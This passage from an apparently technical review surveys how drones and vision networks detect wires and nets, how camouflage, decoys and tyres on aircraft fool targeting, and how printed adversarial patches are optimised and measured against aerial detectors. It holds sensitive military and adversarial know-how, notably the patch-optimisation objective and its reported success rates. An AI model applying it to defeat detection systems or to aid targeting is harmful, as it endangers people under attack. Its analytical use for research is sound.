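A mesh with 1-millimetre strands every 5 centimetres is 96 percent open, so most of a lidar's light goes through the holes. Even a pulse that strikes a strand usually strikes the background too, because a laser beam has some width. Suppose the beam is 2 centimetres wide at the mesh, 6 metres away, and a wall stands at 12 metres. One strand intercepts about 5 percent of the light and the wall receives the other 95. The strength of an echo falls with the square of the distance, so if both surfaces reflect equally well,

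wall echo ÷ strand echo = (0.95 ÷ 12²) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 6²) ≈ 4.8

A lidar that reports only the strongest echo misses the strand and places the nearest surface at 12 metres. Many lidars can report several echoes per pulse, which helps if the strand's echo is strong enough to register. Software may still delete that echo later, because a few isolated points in mid-air look much like rain, dust or noise.

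Depth cameras also have trouble with thin obstacles. Many are stereo pairs that project an infrared pattern to add texture. They match small windows of pixels between the two images, and when a window contains a thin strand and a large area of wall, the best match usually gives the depth of the wall.

*Skyshield* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several sensors detected a steel wire 0.86 millimetres thick and a kite string 0.33 millimetres thick. The depth camera and the lidar missed both completely. An ordinary camera with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels recorded only faint traces, which background clutter easily hid. The comparison covered one model of each sensor and used single strands rather than a mesh.

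Tests with transparent plastic provide some indirect evidence that depth cameras match the background. In *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) placed a film 0.02 millimetres thick one metre from several sensors. The lidar failed on it completely. A depth camera detected the film, but less accurately with its infrared projector on than off. The team suspects that the projected pattern led the camera to match objects behind the film. The comparison with netting is only partial, because light passes through a film but around a strand.

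### Finding wires with cameras

Stereo depth is unreliable on wires, so Dubey and colleagues detected each wire in a single image and treated it as a solid slab reaching from 4 to 20 metres away. The system then combined views from several places to narrow down the wire's true position. The team trained their detection network on artificial wires drawn over real video frames and refined it with a few labelled photographs of real ones. False detections made the drone fly erratically or left it with no path to follow, so the system ignored pixels with a confidence below 95 percent and removed small isolated patches. The team showed the drone avoiding real wires outdoors. They also reported that Skydio, a drone maker they considered arguably the leader in obstacle avoidance, admitted that its technology could not detect wires, though the company has since released newer models.

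Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk (2024), in *UCorr*, tried to learn the distance as well. Their network compares two successive images from one camera, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones as the drone moves. It marks the pixels that belong to wires and estimates the depth of the whole scene. No real aerial images had labels for both wires and exact depth, so they used 38,000 images from 380 simulated flights and kept 40 of the flights for the final test.

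The network found about 61 percent of the wire pixels, but only about 25 percent of the pixels it marked belonged to wires. Its intersection over union, the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the number that are marked or truly wire, was 0.138 out of a possible 1. This measure penalises small errors on thin objects heavily. If the network marks a one-pixel wire one pixel too high, the overlap is zero, although a drone could still steer by the result. The errors in estimated distance are more worrying, because the average relative error on wires was 0.564, equivalent to more than 3 metres for a wire 6 metres away.

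A standard network without the comparison between images scored 0.123 for overlap and 0.606 for wire-depth error, so the new design was modestly better. An earlier dilated network, from the same line of work as the detector in *DROAN*, scored 0.030 for overlap. These figures are for simulated wires, and Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk did not test whether a drone using the network would avoid obstacles.

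Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal as soon as it detects a change in brightness, rather than waiting for the camera to take a whole picture at a fixed interval. A thread moving across the view produces two narrow bands of signals close together, one from its leading edge and one from its trailing edge. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to detect these paired bands in indoor and outdoor recordings of their steel wire and kite string.

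Their network achieved a Dice score of 0.709 (twice the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by their combined size). Two conventional line finders, including the Hough transform, scored 0.117 and 0.134 on the same data. Processing took 21.2 milliseconds on a computer small enough for a drone, and a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel 21 centimetres in that time. This is the strongest published result here on threads less than a millimetre thick, but it comes from a short poster about detection, with no avoidance flights. An event camera also depends on movement across its view, and a thread straight ahead of the drone moves the least.

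### Radar and ultrasound

Radar has the best flight results against real wires. *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (Malleo and Ebeido, 2026) describes a drone fitted with six small radars covering nearly every direction. The researchers flew it at a disused stretch of power line about 35 metres long, with three conductors 20 millimetres thick and one 10 millimetres thick. The forward radar typically detected the lines from beyond 10 metres, well over the 6 metres in the stopping example.

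A smooth wire reflects radar somewhat like a mirror. When the radar faced within about 30 degrees of perpendicular to the wire, the point it detected was approximately the closest point on the wire. The software could therefore steer around that point without reconstructing the whole wire. At high speed, it braked the drone as soon as a detected point was closer than the drone's stopping distance plus a margin.

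The drone also avoided a steel wire 1.2 millimetres thick, the thinnest the team had available. Malleo and Ebeido do not give the number of attempts, so their flights show that radar can work but not how often. The top speed is also uncertain, because the caption for the fast run reports avoidance at upwards of 10 m/s, while the text describes an approach at 5 m/s.

Metal conducts electricity and reflects radio waves strongly, but many nets are plastic. In the sensor comparison by Velmurugan and colleagues, radar worked in most conditions but could not detect the plastic film at all. The steel wire result therefore doesn't show that radar would detect a nylon net.

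Ultrasound does reflect from plastic. Velmurugan and colleagues built a 460-gram drone, 16 centimetres across, that avoided obstacles by detecting echoes of its own ultrasonic chirps. The main difficulty was propeller noise, which was louder than the echo of a 6-centimetre plastic pole one metre away. The team shielded the sensors with foam and trained a network called Saranga to pick out faint echoes from 32 successive measurements. The drone got through a course of seven thin obstacles without a collision in 17 of 21 trials, and past walls of transparent film in 17 of 22.

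The "thin" obstacles were plastic and aluminium poles between 1.5 and 6 centimetres thick, far thicker than a wire or a net's strands. Even so, the drone detected them only within 40 centimetres, which often left too little time to dodge. With larger obstacles, its success rate fell from 100 percent at 1 m/s to 73 percent at 2 m/s. Ultrasound may therefore suit small, slow drones that cannot carry heavier sensors, but its range is much too short for the 10 m/s example.

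The same experiments provide a little accidental evidence about netting. Safety nets surrounded the indoor flying area, where the team compared Saranga with an older ultrasound method, BatDeck, on a cluttered course. They recorded 11 net collisions in 17 trials with BatDeck and three with Saranga. The nets were not intended as test obstacles, and the counts do not show whether the drones failed to detect them or turned away too late.

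### Tests against fence and mesh

The closest thing to a standard test of drones against mesh is DECISIVE, which the University of Massachusetts Lowell developed for the US Army. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) specifies panels of plastic mesh and chain-link fence, each 1.5 metres square, as well as a wall and a door. The drone flies at each panel head-on, sideways and at 45 degrees, five times for each approach. Evaluators record whether it detected the obstacle, whether it avoided a collision and, if not, whether it survived. The handbook describes fence and mesh as significantly harder for drones to perceive than walls and doors.

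The avoidance part of the test produced no results. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) explains that several of the eight drones lacked reliable indoor obstacle avoidance, and that the machines were too fragile to risk a failure. The handbook prints avoidance percentages for mesh and fence, but these should not be read as measurements, because it labels them as example data and some, such as 10 percent, could not come from five flights.

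Instead, the team measured how well drones withstood collisions, using the three models that had guards or cages around their propellers. Each drone was due to hit each obstacle 25 times:

| Drone | Plastic mesh | Chain-link fence | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyability Elios 2 GOV | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cleo Robotics Dronut X1P | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Vantage Robotics Vesper | 13 | 16 | 1 |

The numbers show the runs in which the drone hit the obstacle and kept flying without any failure. The Vesper scored low partly because the team called off eight runs on mesh and seven on the fence to protect the drone after earlier damage and firmware problems. The handbook calls for a speed of about 0.5 m/s for human-piloted drones, so the results are weak evidence about fast impacts. The tests also used stiff panels, which can't wrap around a propeller or its guard as a loose net can.

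*UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports a second phase of more than 100 tests of the same eight models in urban settings. These included flights through narrow alleys and in wind, but none against fence or mesh. None of the studies described here used fabric netting as the obstacle to avoid.

### Chains and gates on the road

On roads, a chain across an entrance poses a similar problem, although a car has more room for sensors and computing than a small drone. A car moving at 5 m/s (18 km/h) that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 5 metres. At that distance, a chain 1 centimetre thick covers 0.64 of a pixel in the example camera. Cameras on autonomous cars usually have finer resolution, and Waymo's cars add lidar and radar, so autonomous cars should get more information about the chain than this figure suggests.

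Waymo's cars hit such barriers anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, covers 1,212 vehicles running older versions of its fifth-generation driving software. In May 2024, NHTSA asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022. Waymo later supplied details of nine more, bringing the total to 16, with no injuries. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* attributes all 16 to the regulator's investigation, but the filing shows that nine came from Waymo.

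The filing attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. It does not give the number in each category or say how many involved chains rather than gates, which are often large and easy to see. The 16 collisions therefore cannot all count as failures to detect something thin. In some, the car may have detected the barrier but misjudged whether it blocked the way.

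Waymo's remedy was to update the software, leaving the sensors unchanged. It released the update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on every affected car by 26 December, months before it filed the recall in May 2025. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the filing does not include a collision rate from before or after. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, before installation was complete, and the filing does not include the software version that car was running. If the update worked as Waymo says, the sensors were already recording enough to avoid at least some of these barriers, and the problem was in how the software processed the data.

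### Nets over Ukrainian roads

The largest use of anti-drone netting is in Ukraine, where crews have hung nets above and beside roads near the front to protect traffic from small attack drones. The protected length is more than 1,000 kilometres in some published totals and more than 2,200 in others. Both could be right if they refer to different dates or if one includes planned stretches. Without a dated official count of finished road, "more than 1,000 kilometres" is the safer figure.

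Most of the drones flown against these nets have a human pilot who steers by live video. A net can stop such a drone by tangling its propellers or holding it away from the vehicle below. The scale of construction suggests that Ukrainian commanders consider the nets worth the labour, but it does not show what share of drones they stop. Measuring that would require counting every attempt, including those where the pilot turned away or the drone got through.

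A pilot's collision with a net is also weak evidence about machine perception. The pilot may have missed the strands in a poor video image, seen them too late, or seen them and taken the risk. Autonomous software would work from different data. The public evidence on how well it detects netting is little more than the studies of wires and film and the accidental collisions in the ultrasound experiments. Those studies make it plausible that many autonomous drones would fail to detect a net in time, but nobody has measured how often.

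Whether a drone can detect a net may matter less to the people under the net than to the drone's operator, because the net is a physical barrier either way. A drone that fails to detect the net flies into it, and one that detects it still has to stop or find another way. Better perception would therefore save more drones but would not necessarily get them past the net. Netting can also hide what is beneath it, but that depends on how well the drone can see the target, not the net.

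## Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage works only if it keeps the drone, or the person watching its video, from recognising the target, whereas a net over a road can stop a drone that never detects it. There are three ways to prevent recognition. Blending removes the differences in colour, brightness and texture that set an object apart from its background, as when a crew parks a lorry under scrub-coloured netting. Disruption leaves the object in plain view but breaks up its outline with bold patterns or added shapes. A decoy is a false object that draws attention or fire away from the real one.

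Each method produces a different error. Blending leaves a detector too little evidence, so it reports nothing. Disruption leaves plenty of evidence, but it no longer fits the class that the detector learned. A good decoy makes the detector report something that isn't there. None of these methods requires access to the model, whereas the computed textures that some papers also call camouflage are calculated using a model. A soldier with a paintbrush needs only to guess which cues the software relies on, but usually cannot check the result before a drone arrives.

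### A vehicle eight pixels wide

At long range, a detector has very little to work with. A vehicle 2.5 metres wide, seen from 100 metres away in the example camera, covers

320 × 2.5 ÷ 100 = 8 pixels

A vehicle 6 metres long fills about 150 pixels when the drone is directly above it, and fewer than 40 from 200 metres up.

The classical standard for such images is Johnson's criteria, which the US Army researcher John Johnson published in 1958. He measured the detail observers needed to succeed at a task half the time, in line pairs (one dark and one light line) across the target's narrowest dimension. In the table, each pair is counted as two pixels.

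| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Distance for a 2.5-metre vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing that something is there | 1 | 2 | 400 m |
| Recognition: telling that it is a lorry | 4 | 8 | 100 m |
| Identification: telling which kind of lorry | 6.4 | 12.8 | 63 m |

Johnson set these thresholds for human observers, so they are only a rough guide for a neural network. A network may detect faint patterns that people miss, but may lack a person's knowledge of where lorries tend to park. The distances also depend on the lens. If the same 640 pixels covered 20 degrees instead of 90, the vehicle would still be 8 pixels wide at about 570 metres, but the camera would see a much narrower strip of ground.

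Blending gets easier with distance, because the crew has fewer visible details to match, but disruption stops working once the camera can no longer resolve the pattern. Stripes 30 centimetres wide repeat every 60 centimetres, which is two pixels at 96 metres. Much farther away, they merge into an even grey, and the detector receives an image of a plain grey lorry.

### Software for finding camouflaged objects

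Camouflaged object detection is a research field of its own. Its usual task is to mark every pixel of an object that blends into its surroundings. *Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) argues that a bounding box is enough when only the location matters, as in search and rescue or military strikes, and that exact outlines make labelling much more expensive.

The main dataset, COD10K, has 10,000 photographs from photography websites. Of these, 5,066 contain a camouflaged object, 3,000 show only background and 1,934 show objects that are not camouflaged, according to *CAMotion* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for moving camouflaged objects. Researchers also use CAMO (1,250 images of camouflaged objects), NC4K (4,121) and CHAMELEON (76, from a Google search for "camouflaged animal").

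Most methods build on SINet, which Fan and colleagues published in 2020 and modelled loosely on a hunting predator. One stage searches the whole image for regions that might hold an object, and another examines those regions and draws the outline. According to *RealCamo* (2025), later designs added further cues:

- Edge and texture cues can reveal a boundary where the colours on both sides match.
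- Frequency analysis measures how finely a texture repeats, so it can separate a moth's wing from bark of the same brown.
- Depth can separate an object from the surface behind it, though software has to estimate it from ordinary photographs.

*COD10K-C* (2026) reports that modern methods score above 0.73 on the Dice measure of overlap on clean COD10K images, but that moderate motion blur may lower this to 0.55. Drone images are routinely blurred. If the example camera turns at 50 degrees a second with an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears by nearly 3 pixels, more than a third of the width of the vehicle seen from 100 metres.

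A network with a good Dice score can still tend to find objects in empty scenes. *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) describes the standard training set as 3,040 images from COD10K and 1,000 from CAMO, all of which contain a camouflaged object. Training on these images alone never rewards an empty result. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) reports that existing methods mark far too many objects in pictures of plain background or of ordinary, visible things. Its benchmark, OPC16K, therefore mixes about 9,000 images of camouflaged objects with 7,000 that contain none. For a drone searching mostly empty ground, avoiding false detections matters more than outlining objects accurately.

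These results carry over only weakly to concealed vehicles seen from the air. The datasets include some people and artificial camouflage, and cues such as a break in texture are not specific to animals. But most of the photographs show animals at fairly close range, and the photographer had already found and framed the animal. A drone looks down on vehicles that may cover 150 pixels in total, under nets and paint that people designed to hide them.

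Depth also helps less from that height. If a drone 100 metres up moves 10 metres sideways over a lorry 3 metres tall, the ground shifts by 32 pixels in the example camera and the lorry's roof by 33, so the lorry's height produces a difference of one pixel. The published scores are good evidence that a network can find a well-hidden animal in a sharp photograph, but they do not give a detection rate for a hidden lorry.

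### Marines under a cardboard box

In the best-known failure in the field, US Marines evaded an AI camera by hiding in a cardboard box rather than using traditional camouflage. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was developing a system to detect people. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* traces the system to DARPA's Squad X programme.

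According to Business Insider's summary, DARPA's team spent six days with Marines improving a robot's detection system. Eight Marines then placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and one walked with branches from a fir tree. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) adds that the system detected neither pair.

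The box hiding the Marines was in full view, and any human guard would have wondered why it was moving. The system probably missed them because it had learned what people look like when they walk or stand, and a moving box resembled none of its examples. Software that reported every moving object would probably have caught the Marines, but it would also have reported every dog and windblown bag. An autonomous car has an easier job here because it should avoid a box in its path whatever is inside.

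This anecdote involves eight people and one unfinished system on a single day. It shows that people without technical knowledge could find gaps in a detector within hours, but it doesn't show how often such tricks would work or whether they would defeat a current model.

### Tyres on aircraft and aircraft on tarmac

A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres laid over its wings and fuselage. Pictures of other types of aircraft covered in the same way confirm the practice, but its purpose is less certain.

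People most often cite a statement by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank discussion. Moore said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above once tyres cover its wings, which she called a "classic unclassified example". She did not mention Russia or missiles in this example.

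The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents her remark as official confirmation of its theory, which is more than she said. The theory is still reasonable, because the tyres appeared around the time Ukraine reportedly began using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile with an infrared imaging seeker. Ukraine also already had Storm Shadow missiles, which carry the same type of seeker.

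An image-matching seeker compares the view ahead with a stored reference picture. A common measure of the match is correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and around 0 for unrelated ones. Take a reference in which a bright aircraft fills half the frame and dark concrete fills the rest. If tyres make a share q of the aircraft's pixels as dark as the concrete, then

correlation = √[(1 − q) ÷ (1 + q)]

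Covering a quarter of the aircraft lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.77. Real seekers are more elaborate, and in infrared a tyre's brightness depends mainly on its temperature. The War Zone suggested in *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* that the tyres could also break up the aircraft's infrared signature.

Nobody has published a measurement of whether putting tyres on aircraft works as camouflage. The nearest thing to a test came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones. Some of the aircraft in Ukraine's video of the strike had tyres on them, according to an Associated Press report in the Arizona Daily Star. However, Ukraine's security service said an operator and AI jointly piloted the drones. A human pilot can recognise a bomber under tyres, so the attack provides little evidence of how well tyres work against software alone.

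Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on the tarmac. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, told Business Insider that these were probably decoys for attack drones with simple image recognition (RUSI, *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*). A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence ridiculed the idea in the Kyiv Post, but his agency has an interest in making Russian countermeasures look foolish. Neither man said how many weapons, if any, had hit the paintings.

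A painted image of an aircraft is flat, so stereo cameras or lidar could expose it at close range. Its painted shadow matches the sun only briefly each day, and it never moves. According to The War Zone, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, similarly argued that an inflatable fighter alone would no longer convince anyone, and that decoys must also copy a real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

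Cheap decoys can succeed if the other side has no time to inspect them closely. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* describes Russia sending cheap foam drones among armed ones to make Ukraine waste air defence ammunition. At the time of the investigation, more than half of the drones were unarmed decoys, and neither radar nor human specialists could tell them from armed drones in flight. If the defenders had fired at every drone equally, more than half of their shots would have gone to decoys. The decoys fooled radar and people rather than a trained vision network, but an autonomous interceptor would also have to choose whether to fire at a drone that might be unarmed.

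### Striped lorries and drones disguised as birds

In 2026, Russian crews began painting lorries with black-and-white stripes after Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, which made it harder for observers to judge a ship's speed and heading. That rationale does not carry over to recognition networks, which do not estimate speed and heading the way human observers do.

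Two specialists gave RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, a different reason to expect an effect. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said dazzle patterns would certainly affect a detector whose training images contained none. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, but expected any single pattern to work only for a short time. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles to retrain the network, and by then the crews could have changed the paint. Soon afterwards, RFE/RL found a lorry with swirls instead of stripes.

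The success of these tricks therefore depends largely on how quickly developers retrain their models. Moore complained at CSIS about models that developers update perhaps twice a year. She said that if they took six months to counter the tyres on the wings, an adversary could put something else there the next day. Zebra stripes also carry a risk for the Russians. Few civilian lorries have them, so a retrained network could treat them as a reliable sign of a military target, and a human operator can spot them at once.

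De Cubber said developers might avoid training the network to recognise lorries of every colour because a detector for military buses must not also pick out school buses. Civilian and military traffic share these roads. Defining the target narrowly protects civilians but also makes disguise easier. The photographs show that crews are painting lorries, but the claim that this affects drones is based on expert opinion. Ukraine's defence technology organisation Brave1 would say only that both sides keep adapting.

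Russia has also reportedly built some drones to look like birds. Khomenko's *Russia Reportedly Deploys Bird-Like Spy Drones to Outsmart Detection* describes a crashed drone with a beak-shaped nose and wings that imitate feathers. The disguise is plausible because an outline remains visible at distances where painted detail blurs. However, the claims about its use come from Telegram channels and concern detection by sight and sound rather than by a neural network.

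### Heat, radar and heated decoys

A thermal camera can reveal a vehicle that paint and foliage hide from an ordinary camera, because it records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. This radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface at 37°C emits about 14 percent more than the same surface at 27°C. A recently driven lorry can therefore stand out from cool grass even when their colours match.

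United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express as saying that a paint pattern would make no difference to thermal sensors. That is broadly right at night, because most paints emit heat about equally well whatever their colour. But in strong sunlight, black stripes warm up more than white ones, so a thermal camera could pick up some of the pattern.

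Thermal sensing has spread to cheap weapons. IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026) reports that in 2025 Ukraine found wreckage of Russia's Shahed attack drones containing thermal modules that could lock onto targets at night. But the smallest thermal cameras have far fewer pixels than ordinary cameras. With 160 pixels across the example camera's 90-degree view, the 2.5-metre vehicle would be 2 pixels wide at 100 metres, which is enough to detect it under Johnson's criteria but not to recognise it.

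Temperature differences also change over time. A lorry that has stood all night may be as cold as the ground, and around dawn and dusk warm and cool surfaces are often briefly the same temperature. An insulating cover can hide a warm engine for a while. A heater inside an inflatable decoy vehicle can imitate a running engine. To look convincing in a detailed thermal image, the decoy has to be warm in the right places, such as the engine, exhaust and tyres, but if it is only 2 pixels wide in the image, a single warm patch might be enough.

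Radar and near-infrared cameras can detect some camouflage and decoys that fool ordinary cameras. Healthy leaves reflect near infrared strongly and many green paints do not, so a lorry that matches a hedge to the eye can look dark against it in near infrared. Radar can detect metal through many fabrics. Paints that copy the reflectance of leaves can counter near-infrared cameras, and decoys can carry reflectors to fool radar.

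Using several bands makes deception more expensive, but the designer still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose a visible-light detector finds 50 percent of concealed vehicles and a thermal one finds 60 percent. Decoys fool the visible-light detector 80 percent of the time and the thermal one 30 percent. If the errors are independent, the two possible rules give these results:

| Report a vehicle when | Concealed vehicles reported | Decoys reported as vehicles |
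|---|---|---|
| either detector finds one | 80% | 86% |
| both detectors find one | 30% | 24% |

A detector that accepts a signal in either band will find most hidden vehicles but also mistake most decoys for real ones. Requiring signals in both bands rejects most decoys, but a crew can then avoid detection by hiding its vehicle in just one band. A drone that only alerts an operator can use the looser rule, but one that selects targets on a road full of civilian lorries needs the stricter rule, even though it will miss more hidden vehicles.

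## Printed patterns designed to fool recognition

Someone with a copy of a recognition network can calculate a pattern that makes the network fail, then print the pattern and fix it to a road sign, a roof or a whole vehicle. Researchers call this printed pattern an adversarial patch. It works because networks are sensitive to calculated changes, but it does not have to be subtle, since it can use any printable colour within its borders. The main difficulty is making a pattern that still works after printing, in changing light and when viewed by a moving camera.

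### Averaging over many views

An attacker who alters a digital image knows exactly which pixel values the network will receive. A sticker on a stop sign looks different in every image, and a pattern calculated for one photograph often fails once the camera moves. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and colleagues formalised. It searches for the pattern that causes the most error on average over many simulated viewing conditions:

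maximise over δ in P: average over t in T of L(θ, A(x, δ, t), y)

- δ is the pattern, and P is the set of patterns a printer can reproduce.
- t is one combination of conditions, such as distance, angle and lighting, and T is the range of conditions the attacker expects.
- A(x, δ, t) is the image a camera would record of the scene x under those conditions, with the pattern in place.
- y is the correct answer, L is the loss, and θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed during the search.

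In Mądry and colleagues' worst-case objective, the attacker may choose a new change for every image, but a single printed pattern has to serve for all of them. Suppose a camera is equally likely to view a sign from any of five positions. A pattern that always works from one position and never from the others has an average success rate of 20 percent. A pattern that works 40 percent of the time from every position averages 40 percent, so a search for the highest average would generally favour it, even though it isn't reliable from any position.

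Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured what this compromise costs. They calculated patches for vehicle roofs in a simulated city seen from the air, and attacked a small segmentation network called SegFormer-B0. On 24 images taken from almost directly overhead, they compared one patch meant for every vehicle with patches calculated separately for each image:

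| Patch | Images in which the attack succeeded | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One for all vehicles, within printing limits | 42% | 3.0% |
| One for all vehicles, any pixel values | 58% | 6.5% |
| One per image, within printing limits | 100% | 26.2% |
| One per image, any pixel values | 100% | 47.0% |

A patch tailored to a single image made the network miss much of the vehicle around it. The general-purpose patch hid little more than the part of the roof it covered. Per-image patches are not practical attacks, because nobody can reprint a sticker for every image, but published pictures of a small patch hiding a whole vehicle may show patches of this kind.

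### What printing, distance and angle take away

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less saturated than the requested ones. A search for a pattern that doesn't account for this can produce colours that will print duller.

A patch's fine detail is lost when the camera is too far away. The patches in the simulated city were 2 metres wide and had 256 cells along each side. Each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a patch was about 36 pixels wide and each pixel averaged roughly 7 by 7 cells. In the example camera, a 2-metre patch seen from 50 metres is 12.8 pixels wide. Motion blur of nearly 3 pixels, as in the earlier example of a turning camera, would smear it by more than a fifth of its width.

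A flat patch on a roof looks narrower when seen at an angle. Its apparent area shrinks with the cosine of the camera's angle from the vertical, to half its full size at 60 degrees and about a third at 70.

Shrestha and colleagues found that their printable patch became much less effective with height and viewing angle. In nearly vertical views, it fooled SegFormer-B0 in 69 percent of images taken from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, its success rate fell from 29 percent within 10 degrees of the vertical to 7 percent between 30 and 40 degrees, and to zero beyond 60. Foreshortening cannot explain the whole decline with angle, because at 35 degrees the patch still has 82 percent of its full apparent area. The team had also optimised the patch only for views within 8 degrees of the vertical, and at the same height, a slanted view is from farther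 away.

An attacker can include all these effects in the simulation, but each one narrows the choice of patterns. In a separate comparison with a smaller patch, the full set of limits reduced the number of values the search could adjust from 196,608 to 378, and success fell from 4.2 to 0.1 percent. Those limits included keeping the patch close to an ordinary cargo design, so printing alone did not cause the whole drop.

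### From stop signs to whole vehicles

Early physical attacks used small printed objects. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with patterned spectacle frames and introduced a score that penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce. In 2017, Brown and colleagues showed that one patch could dominate a classifier's output regardless of the rest of the image. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues attacked traffic sign recognition with printed alterations to the signs, designed to work at a range of distances and angles. Other teams later made patches and clothing that hid people from detectors. The more recent FlyTrap umbrella targets drones that follow a person.

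A flat patch may be out of view from the other side of a car, so researchers began to calculate textures for the whole body. This requires software that can predict how a change in paint would alter the image from any direction. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, trace how the methods developed. Early teams trained a network to imitate the rendering software, or searched for textures by trial and error with a genetic algorithm. Later teams used differentiable renderers, which calculate directly how each point of paint affects each pixel, so they could optimise a texture in the same way as a flat patch. Newer work also includes changes in weather and light.

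### Patches against detection from the air

Two studies from 2026 examined whether patches calculated on a computer still work against aerial detectors once printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, an older detector they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars, with full access to its weights. One design was a patch on the car's roof, and another used printed strips on the ground around the car.

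In digital tests, the strips reduced by an average of 86 percent the detector's confidence that it had found an object, and the roof patch reduced it by 73 percent. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. On a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, it reduced confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of the normal level, depending on the car and conditions, while the strips reduced it to 43 percent for one car and 75 percent for another. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better because it moves with the car, while strips on the ground work only if they stay lined up with it.

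The outdoor measurements may not be new, since the caption of the results table cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. They are also ratios of average confidence, which do not show how often the detector missed a car. In a car park filmed by a drone from about 60 metres, confidence ranged from 21 to 75 percent of normal with the same type of roof patch.

A second problem is that a random pattern did much of the same damage in the digital tests. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.2 percent on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed objects and false detections. The calculated roof patch reduced this to 6.0 percent, while a random colourful pattern of the same size reduced it to 20.0 percent, nearly three quarters of the same drop. The random patch lowered the detector's confidence by 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for the calculated one. The outdoor results include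 no random patch for comparison.

Woo and Lee also report that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the search did not help. That is true for confidence, but patches trained with weather lowered mean average precision more than those trained without it in all three layouts they tested.

Shrestha and colleagues made the comparison with an uncalculated design central to their study. They subtracted its success rate from that of the calculated patch:

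net success = success with the calculated patch − success with a plain design of the same size

The researchers tested 11 networks on 2,534 simulated images of three vehicles that the search had not used. The calculated patch worked best against DeepLabv3, a segmentation network that failed on 77 percent of images with the patch and 17 percent with the plain design. On the other five conventional segmentation networks, net success, which accounts for failures with the plain design, ranged from about 2 to 18 percentage points. On the four object detectors it never exceeded 2.6 points, and between half and nine tenths of their apparent failures also occurred with the plain design. Without this comparison, researchers can easily mistake the effect of covering part of a vehicle for the effect of the pattern.

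Limiting the search to colours the team's printer could reproduce had a less predictable effect. Compared with an idealised set of colours, the printable set raised success on three of the six conventional segmentation networks, by up to 12 points. It lowered success by about 12 points on a network that takes its class from a text prompt, and by 1 to 2 points on two detectors. The team tested 11 more patches and found that neither the number of inks nor their saturation explained the difference, so they leave the cause open.

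In the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that reproduced the geometry of a drone's view. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 independent failures is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5 percent when p is 13.3 percent. The test therefore can't rule out the 12.1 percent success rate the simulation had predicted. The 13.3 percent limit is probably too low, because the 21 photographs came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35 percent.

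### Textures that allow for changing light

A texture that covers a whole vehicle has to work from all sides, in both sunshine and shade. Lou and colleagues built their simulation with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as many soft, coloured blobs. The ordinary version mixes an object's colour with the light that fell on it in the photographs. Their version, R-PGA, stores the two separately, so the software can render the same paint under different lighting as it searches for a pattern.

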